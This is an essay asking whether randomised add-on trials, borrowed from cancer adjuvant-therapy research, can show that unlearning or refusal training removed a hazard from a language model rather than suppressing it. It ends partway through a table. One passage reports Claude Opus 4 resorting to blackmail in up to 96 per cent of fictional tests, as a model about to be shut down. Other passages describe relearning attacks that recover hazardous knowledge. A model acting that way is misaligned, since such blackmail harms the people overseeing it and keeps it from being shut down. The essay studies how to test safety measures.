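# Can randomised add-on trials show whether a safety measure has removed a hazard from an AI model?

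## What it means to remove a hazard from a model, and why cancer trials bear on it

In cancer medicine, a randomised add-on trial gives every patient the same first treatment and a randomly chosen group a second one as well. Researchers then compare how often the cancer returns in each group. Doctors ran such trials to test the belief that surgery had removed all of a tumour. Some AI developers now hold a similar belief, that their safety measures have removed a hazard from a model, and it is an open question whether the same kind of trial could test it.

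Suppose a company's new language model gives competent answers on how to make a virus spread more easily. The company trains the model to stop, repeats its tests, and finds that the model now does no better than guessing. The model may have lost the capability, or it may still hold the knowledge and no longer show it. It would pass the same tests in either case, and the difference would appear only later, when somebody retrains the model or finds a prompt that the testers never tried.

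### Where a hazard comes from and how developers treat it

A large language model is a neural network that uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word (a token) in a stretch of text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. Most of the model's abilities come from this stage, including any knowledge of pathogens or hacking it picked up from the text. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the raw predictor into a usable assistant. Fine-tuning is continued training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers rely on it in post-training, and an attacker who has the weights can use it too. All of this training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, which are determined by a number called the random seed.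 Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models.

The hazard a safety measure targets can be a capability or a behaviour. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as "the ability to perform a particular type of task". A behaviour is what the model tends to do when it gets the opportunity. With blackmail, the hazard is the behaviour. Any competent model can write a threatening letter, for example for a character in a novel, and nobody is trying to remove that ability. The worry is that a model acting on its own might send such a letter to an engineer who is about to shut it down.

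The most common treatment is refusal training, which is fine-tuning on examples of an assistant declining harmful requests. Preference training does something similar with a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings which answers people prefer. Machine unlearning tries to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. The developer trains the model on a "forget set" of hazardous material in a way meant to undo what it learned from that material, usually with a "retain set" to protect everything else. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection, which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on harmless text. Circuit breaking, the subject of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), diverts the internal states that accompany harmful output, so that the model cannot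 complete a harmful answer. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed entropy maximisation, which trains the model to guess when it meets forget-set material, by spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens.

Li and colleagues also built a standard test for such treatments. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by experts at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions cover its precursors, its components and closely related topics. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so a model passes if it scores close to that after unlearning.

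Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The first inference is sensible for an untreated model. For a treated model it is the point in dispute, because the treatment may have changed how the model answers without removing what it knows. Li and colleagues also reported that neither adversarial prompts nor linear probes (simple classifiers that read information off a network's internal activations) recovered the lost knowledge. They concluded that unlearned models lack it even after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals. Retraining is a harder test, and unlearning did much worse in later experiments that used it.

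### Removal and suppression

Unlearning research has a standard for removal that does not depend on any particular test. The treated model should be no different from a model that went through the same training without the hazardous data, a never-exposed model. The formal version compares probabilities. Write U for the model that results from training on everything and then applying the treatment, and R for the model that results from training without the forget set. Both are random, because training is. The treatment achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

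Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

The definition requires treated models to have any given property about as often as never-exposed models do. The number ε limits the ratio between the two frequencies, and δ allows a small additional difference. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20 per cent of never-exposed models pass a virology exam. Then between about 17 and 23 per cent of treated models must pass. When both numbers are very small, the two kinds of model are nearly indistinguishable, as *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) puts it, and when both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

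The definition compares populations of training runs, so one treated model that matches one never-exposed model on a list of prompts does not satisfy it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires equal distributions over the randomness of training for exact unlearning. This is one reason a trial with many runs in each group suits the question. The full definition is stricter than safety requires, because differences unrelated to the hazard don't matter. Removal here means that the treated model is no different from a never-exposed model *for this hazard*, including after further training.

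*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) stresses that the formal definition of removal covers only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. A never-exposed model will still get some hazardous questions right by generalising from what it did see. In an experiment with children's stories by Roland and colleagues, small models that had seen no stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as a fully exposed model did 65 per cent of the way through its training. A treated model that does *worse* than the never-exposed one has therefore also missed the standard. The treatment may have damaged neighbouring knowledge, or taught the model to recognise the subject and answer badly.

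Not everyone accepts the never-exposed model as the goal. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, the source of entropy maximisation, calls it impractical to assume an ideal retrained model when evaluating language models, and recommends that an unlearned model avoid the topic or display ignorance of it. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) likewise ask for a system that neither shows nor retains any of the forgotten knowledge. A developer worried about bioweapons may well prefer that goal to matching a never-exposed model. It is hard to reach, though, because Barez and colleagues also warn that models can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge they have kept. The never-exposed model is still the sensible standard for a claim of *removal*, but under that standard a developer could truthfully claim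 removal for a model that is still dangerous.

In practice, a "never-exposed" model may have seen hazardous text that its filter missed. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, some hazardous text got through the filter. The resulting models predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as a fully exposed model did after 85 per cent of its training.

A hazard may instead be suppressed, meaning that it no longer shows in ordinary use but some residue remains in the model, and further training or the right prompt can bring it back. Xu and colleagues define behavioural suppression in much the same way, as blocking an output while the underlying influence stays potentially recoverable, and they add that refusal alone does not establish removal. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class refusal and preference training as mainly suppressive.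 They write that unlearning is generally meant to achieve real removal, but that recent evidence has cast doubt on whether it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has cited the difficulty of removing knowledge later as a reason to filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data.

### What developers have claimed

Anthropic has also published two of the clearest recent claims of success, one about a capability and one about a behaviour, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence.

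The capability claim dates from July 2026 and concerns GRAM, a pretraining method that Anthropic tested with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds small modules to the network and steers what the model learns from hazardous text into them, so the developer can later delete a module. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, deletion removed the matching capability "about as effectively as never having trained on that data at all". The researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. They compared the models after deletion with models trained from scratch on filtered data, with three training runs per method. Then they fine-tuned every model on 512 passages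 from the missing field, about half a million tokens, and measured again. The GRAM models resisted relearning about as well as the filtered ones. Models treated with entropy maximisation did not. In their own blog post on the work, Roland and colleagues concluded that entropy maximisation only suppresses the knowledge.

The GRAM experiment is close to the right test for removal, since it compares the treated models with models never exposed to the hazard and tries to bring the hazard back through retraining. Its limits are mostly of scale. It measured how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect how well they would perform a real task. The retraining simulated an attacker with few resources, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover part of the capability even from models trained on filtered data. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model. GRAM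 also works during pretraining, so its success offers little support for claims about refusal training and unlearning, which developers apply afterwards.

The claim about behaviour came two months earlier. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials in a set of fictional scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on this evaluation, "that is, the models never engage in blackmail". The German technology site heise wrote in *Anthropic finds answer* that the problem was now considered solved.

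The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It describes evaluations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and it states that a score of zero reflects performance on the current tests and is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". One reason for caution is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on made-up scenarios resembling the test, yet misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues say that training on scenarios like those in the evaluation can suppress misaligned behaviour without the improvement carrying over elsewhere. They checked that the better behaviour survived further training, but this was reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness,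 which is very different from trying to bring the blackmail back.

A never-exposed model would be hard even to specify here. Anthropic traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive, and no one has a list of such text to leave out of training. Xu and colleagues note that language models in general have this problem, because a fact or capability may come from records that nobody can identify.

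### What the cancer trials offer

A surgeon can remove all of a visible tumour and still leave cancer in the patient, because the tumour may already have shed micrometastases, clusters of cells too small for a scan to detect, into other parts of the body. Doctors may therefore give adjuvant treatment, a further treatment such as chemotherapy, after surgery has removed all detectable disease. To find out whether it helps, researchers compare patients who get it with a control arm, a group that has only the surgery. Randomisation assigns patients to the two groups by chance, so that nobody can choose to put the healthier patients in one of them.

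If surgery had removed all the cancer, a further treatment that works only by killing cancer cells would have nothing to act on, and both groups would relapse equally often. If the group given the further treatment relapses less, then cancer must have remained after surgery in at least some patients.

In breast cancer, several such trials found fewer relapses with the added drugs, contrary to what many surgeons firmly believed. Researchers could conclude that cancer cells had remained after surgery without having to see them. This conclusion assumes that the added drugs could affect the relapse rate only by acting on those cells, an assumption that needs more care with models than with tumours. The parts of a cancer trial correspond to those of a model trial as follows.

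| Cancer trial | Trial on AI models | What the AI term means |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Hazard | The dangerous capability or behaviour |
| Surgery | Primary measure | The safety intervention that supposedly removed the hazard |
| Micrometastases | Residue | Whatever part of the hazard is still in the model afterwards, visible or not |
| Adjuvant treatment | Add-on measure | A second intervention against the same hazard, after the primary one |
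| Surgery-alone arm | Primary-only arm | The group that gets the primary measure and nothing more |
| Patient | Training run | One complete execution of a training procedure, with its own random seed |
| Follow-up for relapse | Relapse test | A fixed amount of further training or prompting, then a new measurement of the hazard |

A tumour grows back by itself, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, so the experimenter has to try to bring the hazard back. A trial on models should also include a positive control, a group of models known to retain some of the hazard, to show that the experiment could have detected it.

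The never-exposed model has no counterpart in the table, because no doctor can rerun a patient's life without the tumour. AI researchers can train a model without the forget set, which gives them a more direct test than oncologists have, but they often cannot afford to. Roland and colleagues needed five separate training runs to produce filtered models for five combinations of subjects, and a single extra pretraining run is very expensive at the size of a leading commercial model. For a behaviour like blackmail, there may be no forget set to leave out. An add-on trial avoids both problems, because it compares treated models with other treated models and could start from an existing pretrained model.

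Nobody appears to have proposed such a trial for AI models. The proposal examined here combines the literature on adjuvant trials in oncology with research on whether unlearning lasts.

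## What cancer trials against surgery alone showed

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer on the American surgeon William Halsted's theory that a large enough operation would cure it. His radical mastectomy removed the breast, the chest muscle beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, small glands that breast cancer often reaches early. Most recurrences appeared close to the site of the operation, so Halsted concluded that surgeons had been cutting too little. According to *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* (Cavalcante, Millen and colleagues, 2020), he also thought that the disease spread in an orderly way, first to the armpit nodes and only then to distant organs. On this view, a wide enough operation could remove the cancer before it reached those organs.

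Halsted's operation reduced recurrences near the scar, but almost half the patients died of distant recurrences within the first few years. Halsted responded by proposing to extend the operation as far as the neck. Of 40 women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes in the neck, three survived. These results counted against the theory but did not refute it, because a defender could always reply that the surgeon had operated too late or removed too little.

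Bernard Fisher, who led a network of American hospitals called the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), suspected that breast cancer had often spread through the body before anyone found it. If so, a wider operation would not help, but a drug carried throughout the body in the blood might. The network's B-04 trial, which began in 1971, tested the idea about surgery. It randomised 1,079 women whose armpit nodes felt normal to a radical mastectomy, a simple mastectomy that left the nodes in place, or a simple mastectomy with radiotherapy. After 25 years, the groups did not differ significantly in distant spread or survival.

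### The first trials with added drugs

Trials were already testing the drug half of the idea. Anampa, Makower and Sparano (2015), in *Progress in adjuvant chemotherapy for breast cancer*, date the first randomised trial to 1958, when the NSABP began giving some women the drug thiotepa after a radical mastectomy. Ten years later, the NSABP reported fewer recurrences among premenopausal women with cancer in four or more nodes. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, because with enough subgroups, one will usually do well by luck. But in 1975, a second trial found a benefit from a related drug, L-phenylalanine mustard (L-PAM).

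The trial that changed practice began in Milan in 1973. It enrolled women with cancer in the armpit nodes, who all had a radical mastectomy. The trial then randomly assigned them to no further treatment or to twelve monthly cycles of CMF, a combination of cyclophosphamide, methotrexate and 5-fluorouracil. The control group had 179 women and the treated group had 207. By the first report in 1976, about 5 per cent of the treated women had relapsed, against 24 per cent of the controls, according to Davey, Lowery and colleagues (2021), *MicroRNA Expression Profiles and Breast Cancer Chemotherapy*.

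The Milan researchers followed these women for up to 28.5 years. The treated women relapsed or died at a rate 29 per cent lower than the controls (a hazard ratio of 0.71 for disease-free survival), and their death rate alone was 21 per cent lower (a hazard ratio of 0.79 for overall survival). A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups and is unrelated to the "hazard" in an AI model. The early gap between the groups had narrowed a good deal but not closed. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, which pools the world's trials, combined the results for CMF and found 10.2 percentage points fewer recurrences at ten years and 4.7 points fewer deaths.

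When the first of these trials began, it was still controversial whether women with apparently early breast cancer already had distant metastases. The trials showed that chemotherapy postponed recurrence. Henderson (1990), in *Adjuvant chemotherapy for early breast cancer*, took this as proof that patients have "well established micrometastases at the time of diagnosis".

The drug trials were stronger evidence of this than the relapses in the control group. A tumour that appears in the lung two years after a mastectomy presumably grew from cells that the surgeon missed, but Halsted's followers could blame that particular operation and say a better one would have prevented the relapse. The drug trials were harder to explain away because the drugs changed what happened after the operation without improving the operation itself.

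The conclusion applies to the group as a whole. Henderson notes that the benefit is never really evident in an individual patient. A treated woman may stay well because of the drugs, or because surgery had already cured her. Surgery alone cured many people. Henderson estimated that 50 to 75 per cent of women whose nodes were free of cancer had no distant metastases. The trials refuted the claim that a complete operation always removes the disease, but they are consistent with it often doing so.

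### Two trials with opposite results

Forty surgeons in the English West Midlands entered their patients into two concurrent trials between 1976 and 1984. Each woman had a simple mastectomy, and the surgeon sampled her armpit nodes. Women whose nodes contained cancer were eligible for one trial, and the rest for the other.

*West Midlands Oncology Association trials of adjuvant chemotherapy in operable breast cancer* (Morrison, Howell and colleagues, 1989) reports a trial that randomised 569 women with diseased nodes to no further treatment or eight courses of five drugs, the three in CMF plus doxorubicin and vincristine. Half of the untreated women had relapsed after 628 days, and half of the treated women after 1,057 days, about 14 months later. At five years, 38 per cent of the treated women were free of relapse, against 27 per cent of the controls. If the drugs had no effect, chance would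 produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The drugs did not measurably prolong life, though. Of the 294 treated women, 143 died, as did 140 of the 275 controls.

The second trial, which Morrison, Howell and colleagues (1989) reported in a companion paper of the same title, had 574 women with clean nodes. The researchers expected chemotherapy to do more good here, because experiments suggested that it works best when there is least tumour to kill. The treated group took chlorambucil, methotrexate and 5-fluorouracil by mouth on two days out of every 21, a different and gentler-looking combination than in the first trial. The treatment had no detectable effect. At five years, 73 per cent of the treated group and 71 per cent of the control group were free of relapse, and 56 women had died in each group.

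The surgeons had certainly not removed all the cancer in the trial behind the second result. Of the 270 controls whom the researchers followed for relapse, 88 relapsed, 37 of them in distant parts of the body. The added drugs still made no difference, so an add-on trial with more than 500 patients failed to reveal cancer that had remained after surgery in many women. It would therefore be a mistake to take the result as support for Halsted.

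There are three plausible reasons. One is that the drugs were too weak. Henderson mentions that some critics wanted to dismiss the trial because it used chlorambucil instead of the more usual cyclophosphamide. Morrison and colleagues had evidence on both sides. In the pooled data, combinations based on CMF reduced relapses more than other combinations did, but not by a statistically significant margin, and a small Swiss trial had reported a benefit from the same three drugs that failed in the West Midlands. A treatment can have obvious effects on the patient without visibly affecting the cancer. These drugs lowered white blood cell counts at least as much as the five-drug combination, and more than nine in ten women felt sick at some point.

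Another possible reason is dilution. Women whom surgery has already cured cannot benefit from more treatment, but they are counted in both groups, which shrinks the difference between them. Suppose a drug prevents three relapses in ten. Among 100 women with diseased nodes, about 73 would relapse within five years without the drug, so it would spare about 22 of them. Among 100 women with clean nodes, about 29 would relapse, so it would spare about nine. Henderson likewise argued in general terms that the proportional reduction is probably the same in both kinds of patient, but that the absolute reduction may be too small for any but the largest trials to measure reliably.

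The last possible explanation is chance. The second trial recorded 169 relapses, fewer than half as many as the first. By a standard calculation, that number is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the relapse rate to an increase of about a fifth. The second trial therefore did not rule out the reduction of around 30 per cent seen in the first. A trial with 169 relapses would miss a true reduction of 30 per cent roughly one time in three.

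The two West Midlands trials cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they differed in both patients and drugs. Other trials in women with cancer-free lymph nodes help a little. Morrison and colleagues collected the results of these trials, some of which took only women whose tumours lacked oestrogen receptors and who were therefore thought to be at higher risk.

| Trial in women with clean nodes | Patients analysed | Added drugs | Relapse-free after three or four years, treated and control |
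|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands | 574 | Chlorambucil, methotrexate, 5-fluorouracil | 77% and 74% |
| Ludwig group | 1,275 | One course of CMF | 77% and 73% |
| NSABP, receptor-negative tumours | 679 | Methotrexate, 5-fluorouracil | 80% and 71% |
| Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group, receptor-negative tumours | 406 | CMF and prednisone | 84% and 69% |
| Milan, receptor-negative tumours | 90 | CMF | 89% and 53% |

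The Ludwig trial found a difference of only four points, which was just statistically significant with 1,275 patients. The trials in receptor-negative tumours found much larger differences. Dilution cannot fully explain this, since the NSABP's control group relapsed hardly more often than the West Midlands controls (29 per cent against 26 per cent). The NSABP's drugs may have been better, or receptor-negative tumours may respond more to chemotherapy. The very large difference in the Milan trial comes from just 90 women, and Henderson suspected that if the true effect is modest, some small trials will exaggerate it by chance and others will miss it.

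*A prospective randomised phase III trial of adjuvant chemotherapy* tested 5-fluorouracil with leucovorin in patients with stage II colon cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes. Of the 252 patients given the drugs after surgery, 35 relapsed (13.9 per cent), against 48 of the 248 who had surgery alone (19.4 per cent). The hazard ratio was 0.69, slightly better than the long-run figure for CMF in Milan. But there were only 83 relapses, and the result was not statistically significant. When the researchers counted other events besides relapse, the hazard ratio was 0.95, which is almost no advantage. A doctor could reasonably conclude either that the drugs work but the trial had too few patients to show it, or that they have no effect.

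### Why the control group has to be random

Trials against surgery alone are slow and withhold a possibly useful treatment from half the patients. An alternative is to treat everyone and compare the results with those of earlier patients, known as historical controls. Doctors tried this with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects children and young adults, and then argued about the results for a decade.

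Until the early 1970s the usual treatment for osteosarcoma was amputation, and about 80 per cent of patients died within five years. Misaghi, Goldin and colleagues (2018), in *Osteosarcoma*, infer from this death rate that micrometastases, typically in the lungs, were present before surgery. The limb was gone, so it is hard to see where else the later tumours could have come from. The dispute in this disease was much more about whether drugs could have any effect on the micrometastases than about whether they existed.

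In 1974 two research groups reported encouraging results from giving methotrexate or doxorubicin after amputation. More uncontrolled trials followed, and according to *Current Combined Treatment of High-Grade Osteosarcomas* (1995), they suggested that five-year survival had risen from 17–20 per cent to 39–61 per cent. The Mayo Clinic then reviewed patients it had treated without chemotherapy since 1969 and found that they were also doing better than earlier patients. Perhaps the disease had become milder, or the patients in the new studies had a better prognosis to begin with.

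Better scanning could produce such an improvement with no change in treatment. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that finds small lung tumours an ordinary X-ray would miss. Patients with those tumours no longer qualify for a study of cancer confined to the limb. The patients who still qualify are healthier on average, so they live longer than earlier patients who had the same treatment.

The Mayo Clinic next ran a randomised trial of high-dose methotrexate with 38 patients. Those who had only surgery did surprisingly well, with 44 per cent free of disease, and the drug brought no improvement. As with the second West Midlands trial, the result had more than one possible explanation, because seven of the 20 patients in the treated group never reached the planned dose.

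In Britain, early enthusiasm for chemotherapy prevented a proper test of it. *A trial of chemotherapy in patients with osteosarcoma* (Medical Research Council's Working Party on Bone Sarcoma, 1986) reports that the working party considered including a control group without drugs. After the two reports of 1974, many clinicians felt it would be unethical to deny anyone the treatment, so the working party compared two drug combinations instead. Among 194 patients, neither combination did better than the other. Five-year survival was 27 per cent, compared with 20 to 25 per cent before chemotherapy. Without an untreated group, the working party could not tell whether either combination had helped anyone. It noted that its patients had done much worse than those in the American series, perhaps because the Americans selected theirs more strictly, and acknowledged that little was known about the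 true size of the benefit.

Two small American trials settled the question. Link and colleagues (1986) randomised 36 patients after surgery to a combination of drugs or to observation. At two years, 66 per cent of the treated patients were free of relapse, against 17 per cent of the controls. At six years the figures were 61 and 11 per cent. The controls did about as badly as patients had before 1970, so the disease had not become milder. Eilber and colleagues (1987) gave all their patients chemotherapy and radiation before surgery, then randomised 32 of them to more drugs and 27 to none. Misaghi and colleagues report that 55 per cent of those given more drugs were free of disease at two years, against 20 per cent of those given none. They put survival at 80 and 48 per cent.

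Souhami (1989), in *Chemotherapy for osteosarcoma*, declared the question of natural history and patient selection settled, and Meyers (2021), in *Osteosarcoma*, gives the same account. Fewer than 100 randomised patients were enough to settle it because the effect was so large. The breast cancer trials needed hundreds of patients to detect a much smaller effect.

The historical comparisons turned out to be right about osteosarcoma, at least about the direction of the effect. Most of the patients eligible for Link's trial refused randomisation, and their results were similar to those of the patients who agreed. But nobody could have known this without the randomised group, and historical controls have misled researchers in other cases. *What can we learn from phase II adjuvant trials in melanoma?* gives the example of high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer, which seemed to prolong survival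 when researchers compared their patients with earlier ones. Randomised trials did not reproduce the benefit, because patients on conventional treatment in those trials lived much longer than the historical controls had.

### What the trials left uncertain

A clear difference between randomised groups does not show how the added treatment worked. Chemotherapy can damage the ovaries, which lowers a woman's oestrogen. About three-quarters of breast cancers have hormone receptors, and many of these need oestrogen to grow. So some of the benefit might have come from suppressing the ovaries rather than from killing cancer cells directly.

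There was good evidence for this. In the first West Midlands trial, the drugs delayed relapse by a median of 17 months in premenopausal women and eight months in postmenopausal women, whose ovaries had stopped working. The delay was longest in premenopausal women whose tumours had receptors for progesterone, another female hormone. Half of these women had relapsed by 55 months with the drugs and by 19 months without them. This subgroup had fewer than 100 women. Morrison and colleagues also tabulated eight comparisons from other trials. In five of them, the drugs' effect on relapse was linked to the loss of periods. The team concluded that chemotherapy worked partly through hormones.

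Chemotherapy cannot have worked only through hormones. In the same trial, the drugs reduced the odds of relapse by 37 per cent in women whose tumours had no oestrogen receptors and by 28 per cent in women whose tumours had them. Henderson points out that chemotherapy also shrinks visible metastases and delays recurrence in women past the menopause.

Even if the hormonal explanation is correct, the benefit can still be evidence of residue. If low oestrogen delayed relapse by starving cancer cells, surgery must have left some behind. A benefit would not require any residue if the hormonal change had instead prevented new tumours from forming. The West Midlands researchers counted cancers in the opposite breast as recurrences, and some of those could have been new tumours. But these were the first recurrence in only six treated women and five controls, far too few to account for the result.

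The benefit may also have been a delay rather than a cure. Henderson argued in 1990 that the survival curves of treated patients never levelled off, which they would have done if the drugs had cured some of them. A gap of ten percentage points at five years might mean that one woman in ten was saved, or that every woman gained some time before relapsing. The difference matters to patients. Premenopausal women in the first West Midlands trial gained 17 months without relapse but spent about six months on unpleasant treatment. Postmenopausal women gained only eight months for the same treatment time, which Henderson called "a lot of fuss and bother for very little net gain". The Milan data look more hopeful because a survival advantage remained after 28 years, but this does not prove that the drugs eradicated the disease in anybody.

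If an added drug delays relapse, that is as good evidence as a cure that surgery left some cancer behind, because no drug can postpone the return of a cancer that has gone. The length of follow-up matters much more when the question is whether the *added* treatment removed what was left. The Medical Research Council's working party noted that in several American osteosarcoma series, 60 to 90 per cent of patients were free of relapse at two years but only 40 to 50 per cent at five, so results at two years would have been far too optimistic.

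In B-04, about 40 per cent of the women who had the radical operation had cancer in their armpit nodes, although the nodes had felt normal. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, roughly the same share of those who kept their nodes must also have had cancer in them. Yet Cavalcante and colleagues report that in the group without radiotherapy, fewer than half of these women ever developed visible disease in the armpit, or fewer than 20 in every 100 women in the group. In the rest, the cancer seems to have stayed too small to notice, or the body may have got rid of it.

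So a patient can have residual cancer and never relapse. An add-on trial that counts relapses can detect only the residual cancer that grows. Doctors can accept this limit, because a cancer that stays dormant for 25 years does little harm. But the relapse rate does not measure how much cancer the surgeon left behind.

### Trials that look for the residue first

Newer trials reduce the dilution by testing patients for remaining cancer before randomising them. Dying tumour cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood. A laboratory can look for these fragments a few weeks after surgery, when scans still show nothing. A positive result suggests that cancer remains, and patients who test positive relapse far more often than those who test negative.

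A marker that predicts relapse is called prognostic. Doctors also want *predictive* markers, which identify the patients whom a particular treatment will help. For example, a patient with tumour DNA in the blood may be very likely to relapse and still gain nothing from a drug to which the tumour is resistant. To show that a marker is predictive, researchers have to randomise patients with a positive test to treatment or no treatment, and ideally do the same for patients with a negative test.

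The Australian DYNAMIC trial, published in 2022, randomised 455 patients with stage II colon cancer to two groups. In one, doctors decided on chemotherapy in the usual way. In the other, patients got chemotherapy if a blood test found tumour DNA and none if it did not. Only 15 per cent of the test-guided group had chemotherapy, against 28 per cent of the usual-care group, and relapse-free survival at two years was practically the same (93.5 per cent with the test and 92.4 per cent with usual care). The test therefore safely spared some patients the drugs. Every patient with a positive test was meant to be treated, so the trial could not show how those patients would have fared without treatment, although it is often cited as proof that the test works.

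COBRA, an American trial in an earlier form of stage II colon cancer, included that comparison. It randomised 635 patients to surveillance or to a test followed by chemotherapy if the result was positive. Its first stage tested whether chemotherapy made the tumour DNA disappear from the blood within six months. The DNA disappeared in one of nine treated patients and three of seven untreated ones, and the researchers stopped the trial. Sixteen patients are too few to show much about chemotherapy. But if tests turn negative without treatment, some of the positive results were probably false. Selecting patients with a faulty test brings back the dilution that the selection was supposed to remove.

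The Japanese-led ALTAIR trial, which reported in 2025, compared the drug combination trifluridine–tipiracil with a placebo in 243 patients who had tumour DNA in their blood after surgery for colorectal cancer. Median disease-free survival was 9.3 months with the drugs and about 5.6 with the placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 0.79). Patients in both groups relapsed quickly, so the test had correctly detected remaining cancer, but the drugs were not very good at treating it. In DYNAMIC-III, also from 2025, stronger chemotherapy likewise failed to improve on standard chemotherapy in 259 patients with stage III colon cancer who had tested positive for tumour DNA.

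The clearest success so far is in bladder cancer, and it came after an earlier trial had failed. That trial, IMvigor010, randomised 809 patients after surgery to the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab or to observation, and found no significant benefit. Researchers later tested stored blood from 581 of these patients and found tumour DNA in 214. Among those 214, the drug reduced the rate of relapse or death by about 42 per cent. Patients without tumour DNA did no better with the drug than without it. This pattern is what dilution would produce, with the patients who had no tumour DNA masking the drug's effect in the full trial. But the researchers found it only after the trial had failed, so it needed confirmation.

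The IMvigor011 trial, published in 2025, tested patients' blood repeatedly for up to a year after bladder surgery. It randomised only those in whom tumour DNA appeared, 167 to atezolizumab and 83 to a placebo. Median disease-free survival was 9.9 months with the drug and 4.8 months with the placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.64. Median overall survival was 32.8 months with the drug and 21.1 months with the placebo. Another 357 patients kept testing negative and had no further treatment, but about 12 per cent of them relapsed or died within two years.

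## What a difference between the two arms proves, and what no difference proves

In the breast cancer trials, the added drugs had hardly anything to prevent except the regrowth of leftover cancer. But in a trial on AI models, the relapse test usually involves further training, and a model with no residue may learn the hazard anew during that training. If the add-on measure makes such learning harder, the add-on arm will relapse less often even when the primary measure removed everything.

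### Two explanations for the same gap

Suppose that a share r of the treated runs contains residue, and that a run with residue relapses in the test with probability s. A run without residue can still learn the hazard afresh, with probability b. The primary-only arm then relapses at the rate

r·s + (1 − r)·b

Let e be the share of residue relapses that the add-on prevents, and d the share of fresh-learning relapses that it prevents. The add-on arm relapses at the rate

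r·s·(1 − e) + (1 − r)·b·(1 − d)

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the gap between the arms:

gap = r·s·e + (1 − r)·b·d

Real residue comes in degrees, but this simplified model is enough to show the problem. Suppose that in one trial 40 per cent of runs contain residue (r = 0.4), residue nearly always shows (s = 0.9), fresh learning is rare (b = 0.1), and the add-on prevents half of the residue relapses and none of the others (e = 0.5, d = 0). The relapse rate is 42 per cent without the add-on and 24 per cent with it. In a second trial, the primary measure worked perfectly (r = 0), but 40 per cent of the clean models learn the hazard from the relapse test (b = 0.4), and the add-on prevents 45 per cent of those relapses (d = 0.45). The rates are then 40 and 22 per cent. The gap is 18 points in both trials, but only the first has any residue.

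More runs would not help, because the gap is real in both trials. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats training experiments as a problem of causal inference. It separates internal validity (whether an estimate reflects a real causal effect) from construct validity (whether the treatment and outcome match the research question). Randomisation secures internal validity. An add-on trial meant to test removal can still lack construct validity, because it can correctly measure how much the add-on helps when the question was what hazard remained after the primary measure.

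A benefit therefore refutes removal only if the add-on acts through residue alone, so that b·d is zero or nearly zero. This may be a fair assumption when the relapse test uses harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an ideal in which fine-tuning on harmless data does not bring out the forgotten content in a model retrained without exposure to it. The paper found that such fine-tuning does tend to bring the content back in unlearned models. When the relapse test trains the model on the hazard itself, b can be large.

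An add-on can also have a large d simply because it has damaged the model. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried seven strengths of an unlearning method that pushes a model away from the deleted records while training it on the rest. At four strengths, the average score on a standard test for traces of the deleted records was close to chance, which people usually read as successful forgetting. All four had ruined the model, raising its perplexity on the retained text (a measure of how badly it predicts that text) at least twelvefold. A model this damaged may well be slow to learn a hazard too.

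### Adding models that never had the hazard

Never-exposed models have no residue, so any benefit they get from the add-on must come from blocking fresh learning. Researchers could therefore randomise a set of never-exposed models to the add-on or nothing, alongside the treated ones, and put all four groups through the same relapse test. The never-exposed groups relapse at the rates b and b·(1 − d), which differ by b·d. Subtracting this from the gap among the treated models leaves

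difference of differences = r·(s·e − b·d)

If r is zero, so is the whole expression, whatever the add-on does.

| | Trial with residue | Trial with fresh learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Primary measure alone | 42% | 40% |
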